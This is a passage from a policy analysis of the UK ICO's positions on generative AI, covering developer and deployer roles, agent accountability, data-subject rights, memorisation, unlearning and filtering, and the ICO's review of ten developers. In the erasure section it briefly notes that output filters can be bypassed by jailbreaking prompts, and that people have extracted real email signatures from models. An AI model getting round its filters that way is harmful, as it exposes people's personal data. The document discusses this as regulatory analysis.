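| A fine-tunes Core on its own data to make Core-1, and builds a consumer application on it | A is a controller |
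| B sends its customer data to A for fine-tuning | B is a controller; A is most likely a processor, if B can verify A's guarantees of compliance |
| A fine-tunes Core on B's data to make Core-2 | B is a controller and A a processor, or they are joint controllers |
| A runs Core-2 on its own cloud to produce outputs for B | B is a controller and A a processor, or they are joint controllers |
| A uses what people type into Core-2 to train Core further | A needs B's agreement to a transfer between separate controllers, or is a separate controller under a data-sharing arrangement |

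A's role becomes uncertain at the fine-tuning stage. A is a processor if it follows B's instructions and B has meaningful influence over the overarching decisions. B, the insurer, can reasonably claim that influence if it selects the records, specifies what the model should learn and can test the result. If it uploads a file and receives a model whose workings it does not understand, it probably lacks that influence, and A and B are then joint controllers. The ICO does not say how much influence is enough, and many real arrangements will fall between these two cases.

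The last row matters most commercially, because conversations with real customers are useful training material. Suppose the insurer's policyholders describe their accidents to Core-2, and A wants to train the next version of Core on what they wrote. If A was B's processor for the fine-tuning, B's original instructions do not cover this training, because it has a different purpose. A needs B to agree to transfer the data, with each company acting as a separate controller. If A and B were joint controllers for the fine-tuning, A becomes a separate controller for the new training, because it alone decides the purpose and means. It then needs a data-sharing arrangement with B that follows the ICO's data sharing code.

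Either way, A becomes responsible for the training in its own right. B's agreement does not give A a lawful basis. A policyholder who reported an accident also had no obvious reason to expect a model developer to reuse the report.

### The developers' case for being processors

Developers accept that they are controllers when they build a model. Most of the technology companies and trade bodies that responded denied that the developer remains a controller once a customer deploys the model. They argued that the developer then no longer has enough control over purposes or means and is only a processor. Some, including two developers, accepted that joint control could arise in some scenarios. These respondents still maintained that a deployer usually has an entirely separate purpose, for example when it fine-tunes a model, and is therefore a separate controller.

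They also doubted that joint control would work well. One trade body thought the stronger party might push duties onto the weaker one, and that people's requests for their data could take longer to answer. One technology company said joint control created confusion, and preferred clear contracts with defined roles and liabilities. Cripps, in *Do you agree with the analysis presented in the call for evidence?*, called the ICO's analysis "accurate, sensible and methodical" but also worried about how developers, deployers and the many other companies in the chain would divide the duties in practice.

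The developers' case has some force. A company that supplies payroll software also makes design decisions that affect how its customers process data, and those decisions alone do not make it a controller of their payroll data. The ICO treats generative models differently because training data shapes their behaviour more than it does in simpler systems, and because they can behave in ways the developer did not plan and cannot guarantee to prevent. These are differences of degree, but they make it harder for a customer to give informed instructions.

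In December the ICO kept its position, with some clarifications. Joint control does not mean equal responsibility, and the parties can agree which of them is responsible for what. Other contracts between them cannot override the facts that determine their roles. The information the deployer has and the control the developer gives it will be important in assessing those facts. A developer that wants to be a processor can therefore strengthen its case by giving deployers more information and control.

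Some respondents suggested that a developer could be a processor even when it used a deployer's data to improve its own model, because the deployer would benefit from the improvement. The ICO rejected this argument, replying that a developer that processes data for its own purposes is a controller for that processing, even if its clients benefit. If the ICO had accepted the argument, company A could have trained Core on the policyholders' messages while company B remained responsible for that processing.

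Many respondents again asked for practical examples beyond those in the call. The ICO invited further discussion but added no examples. Of the eight who answered the question about impact, only one expected a major effect on their organisation and two a moderate one. One respondent warned that a broader interpretation of joint control could make it harder to offer AI services.

### Responsibility for AI agents

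The fifth call mentioned agents, AI systems that can plan and act on their own to reach a goal, using other models and tools. The ICO listed interaction with another company's agent among the activities that might be part of the supply chain, but gave no scenario for it. Agents make roles harder to assign because a single task may involve more organisations. For example, an agent that books a business trip might pass the traveller's details between the employer, a model developer, the supplier of a booking tool and an airline.

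In a January 2026 report on agentic AI, the ICO said that organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or integrate into their systems. It also listed the difficulty of determining controller and processor responsibilities among the new risks. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) highlighted the report's statement that AI agency does not remove human, and therefore organisational, responsibility.

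The ICO opened a call for evidence on AI agents on 8 October 2026 and closed it on 20 November. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) lists accountability as one of the call's six themes. The call is not binding, but the ICO plans to use the responses in its statutory code on AI and automated decisions. Stan reports that Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said agents' autonomy was "not an excuse for poor compliance".

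The accountability theme contains five requests for evidence. *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) describes one about what developers should tell deployers so that they can set out controller and processor roles. In 2024, the ICO identified a lack of this information as a reason to treat developers of closed-access models as joint controllers.

The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November while the call was still open, applied the regulator's existing position to advertising. An organisation remains responsible when an agent runs its advertising campaigns. It needs evidence from its suppliers about data sources, purposes, responsibilities and controls, and cannot rely on labels or contractual assurances alone.

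## Individual rights over training data and trained models

A controller must also respond to requests from the people whose data it uses. In May 2024 the ICO's *Generative AI fourth call for evidence* asked how developers of generative models could meet such requests. A company can easily meet a request about a row in its customer database, but doing so is much harder when it has copied the data from the web and trained a model on it.

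### The rights and where they apply

| Right | What a person can ask for | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| To be informed | An explanation of whether and how an organisation uses their data | Exceptions exist when the organisation got the data from another source |
| Access | A copy of the data | The organisation must be able to find the person's data |
| Rectification | Correction of inaccurate data | The person needs evidence that the data is wrong |
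| Erasure | Deletion of the data | Applies only in some circumstances |
| Restriction | A limit on how the organisation uses the data | Applies only in some circumstances |
| Objection | An end to a particular use | The organisation may have compelling grounds to continue |

The ICO applies these rights to personal data used for training, fine-tuning and benchmarking, and to personal data in what users type and what the model produces. The call for evidence also includes the model itself in its conclusion, though not in its opening list.

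The ICO thinks a trained model's weights can contain personal data because of memorisation, even though the model has no searchable copy of its training data. A model retains "imprints" of the data during training and sometimes reproduces passages that the user did not request.

People have extracted real email signatures from generative AI models. A model might invent a plausible telephone number, but it is unlikely to produce a stranger's full signature by chance. Developers have claimed that their models do not store personal data. This is true if storing means keeping a file for each person, but it does not explain how the signatures could be extracted.

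In the rights chapter of its outcomes report, *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*, the ICO reports that technology trade bodies made a different argument, that data in a model is not personal if the developer cannot tell whom it relates to. This gives too much weight to what the developer knows. A developer may not know who wrote a passage about a village doctor, but anyone from the village who read it in the model's output would know at once.

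The ICO's December position is that organisations must be able to fulfil requests for the training data and, "if a model contains personal data", for the trained model too. It did not conclude that every model contains such data. How much a developer must do therefore depends on whether its model does, which outsiders will find hard to check.

### Telling people that a developer has their data

The ICO treats the right to be informed as a prerequisite for the other rights. Under Article 13 of the UK GDPR, an organisation that collects data directly from people, such as a developer that keeps users' prompts for later training, must tell them clearly how it will use the data and what rights they have. If a bank gives customer records to a developer for fine-tuning, it must make clear to its customers that the data is for training AI.

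Scraped data falls under Article 14, which covers personal data that an organisation obtains from a source other than the person concerned. It excuses the organisation from informing each person if doing so would be impossible, take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the aims of the processing. The ICO accepts that this exception is likely to apply to scraped datasets, which may concern millions or billions of people. A developer usually has no address for someone who posted under a nickname, and would have to collect more personal data to find one.

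But a developer that uses the exception must still protect people's rights, and the ICO expects it to publish:

- the sources, types and categories of personal data it used;
- its purposes and lawful basis, including the specific interests it pursues if it relies on legitimate interests;
- a prominent and accessible way for people to exercise their rights.

The ICO gives the example of someone who posts in 2020 about a visit to their doctor. The writer does not expect a developer to scrape the post in 2024 to train a generative model. Some people do not know that information about them is online, because someone else posted or leaked it.

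Developers and industry bodies told the ICO that their public notices already met the requirement, and that a broad category such as "publicly-accessible information" was transparent enough. Civil society groups and the creative industries said that scraping is invisible processing and cannot meet people's reasonable expectations, even if the exception applies.

The ICO's position lies between the two. It does not require a letter to every forum member, but it had already said in the call that "publicly accessible information" was too vague. The patient who wrote about her doctor learns almost nothing from that phrase, since it describes most of the web. If the developer named the forum, she could work out that her post was probably in the dataset and decide whether to object. In December the ICO asked for substantial improvement, more than "a token gesture". It did not say how detailed a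 list of sources must be, although some developers had argued against exhaustive lists.

Many respondents also said that most people are ill-equipped to look for this information or understand the technicalities, and that organisations should not rely on them to do so.

### Finding one person's data, and the limits of Article 11

If the patient does find the notice and asks the developer for a copy of her data and then its deletion, the developer first has to find her posts. It can search the training set for her username, but other members may have quoted her under their own names, and other websites may have copied the thread.

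Some developers say that they cannot identify individuals in their data. Under Article 11 of the UK GDPR, an organisation that does not need to know who people are does not have to collect or keep extra information just to comply with the law. Without this rule, the law would push organisations to build more detailed records of people. If an organisation can show that it cannot identify someone, most of that person's rights do not apply unless they supply information that identifies them.

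In the call for evidence, the ICO said that under Article 11 a developer must explain to the person why it cannot identify them and, if possible, demonstrate it. In one of its two December refinements, the ICO warned developers not to use the article to avoid their obligations. A developer must assess case by case whether it can identify a person, so it cannot declare in advance that its dataset is too large to search. It must also give people an easy way to provide more information. If the patient sends her username and the address of the thread, the developer will find it much harder to claim that it cannot locate her posts.

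This removes the company's easiest excuse, but the person has to give up some privacy. The patient may have posted under a nickname to keep anyone from connecting her with her illness, and she now has to reveal that connection to the company she is complaining about.

### What erasure requires

Once the developer has found the posts, it must decide whether she is entitled to deletion. The ICO says the right to erasure does not apply if the developer relies on legitimate interests and still has an overriding interest in continuing to process the data, which must itself pass the three-part test. The developer must again consider the individual case. It may have a strong interest in using millions of forum posts but hardly any in using hers, since a model trained without hers would work just as well. Developers have a better argument in the cost of removing her data from a model they have already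 trained.

The exemption for overriding interests does not apply to a rectification request if the person has the necessary evidence that the data is inaccurate. Someone who can prove that data about them is false is therefore in a stronger position than someone who wants the developer to delete accurate data.

If the developer accepts the request, it can delete the posts from the training set. This keeps them out of the next model, unless the developer scrapes them from the forum again, but does not change models already trained on them. Respondents discussed three methods for dealing with those models.

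The developer can remove the posts and retrain the model from scratch. This is the most certain method, because the new model has never processed the deleted copy, but it is also the most expensive. Developers and industry bodies mostly called it impractical or not technically feasible. Nobody could retrain a large model after each request. A developer could collect requests and apply them all to its next model, which would make the cost more reasonable, but people would have to wait, and the old model might remain in use. The ICO says organisations should address objection or rectification requests within one month, or three if they need an extension.

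**Machine unlearning.** The developer can try to adjust the existing model so that the posts no longer influence it. One approach is to train it further, making it less likely to reproduce the unwanted passages while preserving its other abilities. This would be much cheaper than retraining if it worked reliably. But the developer can't simply delete what the model learned from one post, because it isn't stored in a separate part of the model. Success is also hard to verify, because a model that reveals nothing from the posts in a hundred tests may still do so in the next. The ICO asked for evidence on unlearning, and noted that Google and NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had launched competitions to improve it. The responses mainly described the method as theoretical, with no current practical use.

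The developer can filter the model's inputs and outputs. An input filter detects and changes certain prompts, and an output filter does the same to certain answers. Technology firms strongly favoured filters, which they can apply quickly and without changing the model. A filter that stops a chatbot from describing the patient's treatment may prevent the harm she fears most.

The ICO said that output filters may not be enough, because they do not remove the data from the model. Civil society respondents also doubted that filters can reliably block that data from outputs, since people can get past them with carefully written prompts (jailbreaking). Filters offer less protection when a developer releases a model's weights, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without them. A filter that blocks a name may also block accurate answers about other people with the same name.

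In May, the ICO also noted that a model may become less accurate or less fair for a community if many of its members have their data removed. For example, a model may handle a regional dialect badly if most speakers of that dialect have opted out. The ICO invited evidence on how to deal with this, but its December chapter on rights did not discuss the issue.

### Whether a model that cannot forget is lawful

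Developers and industry bodies wanted to handle erasure and rectification in the application, mainly through filters. One large developer argued that deployers should be primarily responsible for people's rights, while the creative industries said developers should be.

The creative industries have the better case on training data and models. A company that rents access to a closed model can filter its own product's answers, but it cannot search the developer's dataset or change the weights. The ICO answered that the controller is accountable, and that joint controllers must work out which of them is best placed to respond.

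Civil society respondents went further, arguing that if developers cannot uphold people's rights, developing and deploying the model is unlawful and the developer must retrain it on compliant data. They accepted that new technology may need new ways of meeting existing duties, but rejected untested or unproven methods. They also rejected the argument that innovation can justify keeping a non-compliant model.

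This argument has a good deal of legal logic behind it. The rights existed before the models did, and the companies chose a training method that made those rights difficult to honour. If difficulty were an excuse, a company could weaken people's rights by building its systems badly. But the rights have limits, so a developer that cannot erase someone's data has not necessarily broken the law, because it may have had grounds to refuse the request. The remedy would also be drastic, since a company could have to withdraw a model with millions of users over data that the model may never reveal.

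The ICO accepted part of the civil society case. It had received no "clear and verifiable evidence" from developers or the wider industry about practical measures that would let people exercise their rights. It was increasingly concerned that many organisations could not respond effectively to requests, especially about scraped data. It wrote that without effective tools, their processing "may be unlawful", depending on their lawful basis. It did not say that these organisations must retrain or delete their models.

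The ICO's other refinement in December was that organisations must build the necessary safeguards into new systems from the start, because data protection by design is a legal requirement. A developer might record where each document came from, so that it can find one person's posts later. It might also replace names with codes, or leave out sites where people discuss their health. One law firm recommended precise collection criteria and the exclusion of certain sources. These steps are far cheaper before training than after it, and the ICO had already said in the call for evidence that companies should budget for such costs from the start. A developer that ignored this advice is therefore in a weak position to argue that erasure requests are too expensive to fulfil.

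### Meta and LinkedIn stop and think again

The ICO had a chance to apply some of these ideas while the consultation was still running. In June 2024, days after the fourth call closed, Meta paused its plan to train generative AI on the posts of Facebook and Instagram users in the UK after the ICO asked it to. Meta went ahead in September, after making it simpler for users to object and giving them longer to do so. The ICO said it had not approved the training and that Meta had to ensure and demonstrate its compliance.

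LinkedIn also paused training on its UK members' data. *ICO Statement on Generative AI Model Training*, a note by the law firm RPC, lists what the ICO wanted from companies that train on user data, including clear opt-outs and plain explanations of how they use it. RPC expected LinkedIn to talk further with the ICO before resuming training, perhaps in a different form.

In *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026), the ICO said its engagement with Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta had led to changes in their products. It said an estimated 18 million people in the UK use AI and would benefit. That figure counts users, but the people with the least control over their data include many who have never used these products.

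Objections are also easier to honour on social networks. Meta can notify its users and link each post to an account, so it can exclude the posts of anyone who objects before training begins. Members of a scraped forum have no account with the developer, and training has usually finished by the time they hear of it.

### The report on ten developers

In 2025 the ICO set up a programme to supervise developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. According to Stan, it chose 11 companies based on their risk of breaking the rules, their share of the UK market and their use of higher-risk training data. The ICO suspended its supervision of one of them, Elon Musk's xAI, when it opened a formal investigation into the company's chatbot, Grok. Poireault says the investigation covers X.AI and X Internet Unlimited Company, and concerns their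 use of personal data and Grok's potential to generate harmful sexualised images and videos.

The regulator published its results for the other ten developers on 8 October 2026 in *Building trust and transparency into generative AI development*. The ten were Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. All had made changes or committed to making them. DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) groups the changes into clearer information for the public, stronger mechanisms for exercising rights, and tougher assessments of safeguards.

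Privacy Laws & Business describes Anthropic's and Apple's changes individually. Anthropic updated its privacy policy for non-users, meaning people who may appear in its data but have never used its chatbot. The policy now explains the company's distinct purposes for processing personal data at different stages of model development, as the ICO had asked developers to do in 2024. Apple promised that its privacy documentation would also include the details it is adding to its legitimate interests assessment.

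Both companies improved their documentation, but neither change removes anyone's data from a model. Anthropic's policy helps people who think to look for it, and Apple's public documents may tell people what the company tries to keep out of its training data. The phrase "made, or committed to make" covers both finished work and promises, so the figure of ten is weak evidence of how much had changed by October.

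The report also gives the regulator's position on whether foundation models may contain personal data. Jameson lists this question and people's rights among the five topics of the expectations published the same day. Heaton, a technology consultant, writes in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (2026) that the ICO accepts it is still an open question how people can get their details removed from a model already trained on them.

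The ICO is raising technical challenges with the government, including data protection by design, the principle it told developers to follow in December 2024. It expects privacy-enhancing technologies and other safeguards to mature, which it says will "potentially" give people more privacy without making the models less useful. The ICO sets no date for this in the passage that Privacy Laws & Business quotes.

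In the meantime, Poireault reports that the ICO will keep working with developers that "engage constructively", and will intervene where organisations expose people to avoidable harm or go ahead without adequate safeguards. A developer that answers the ICO's letters, improves its notices and filters its outputs can probably expect continued monitoring, even if it cannot delete one forum member's posts from its model. This is milder than the December 2024 warning implied, and it means the member can exercise her right against the dataset but perhaps not against the model.
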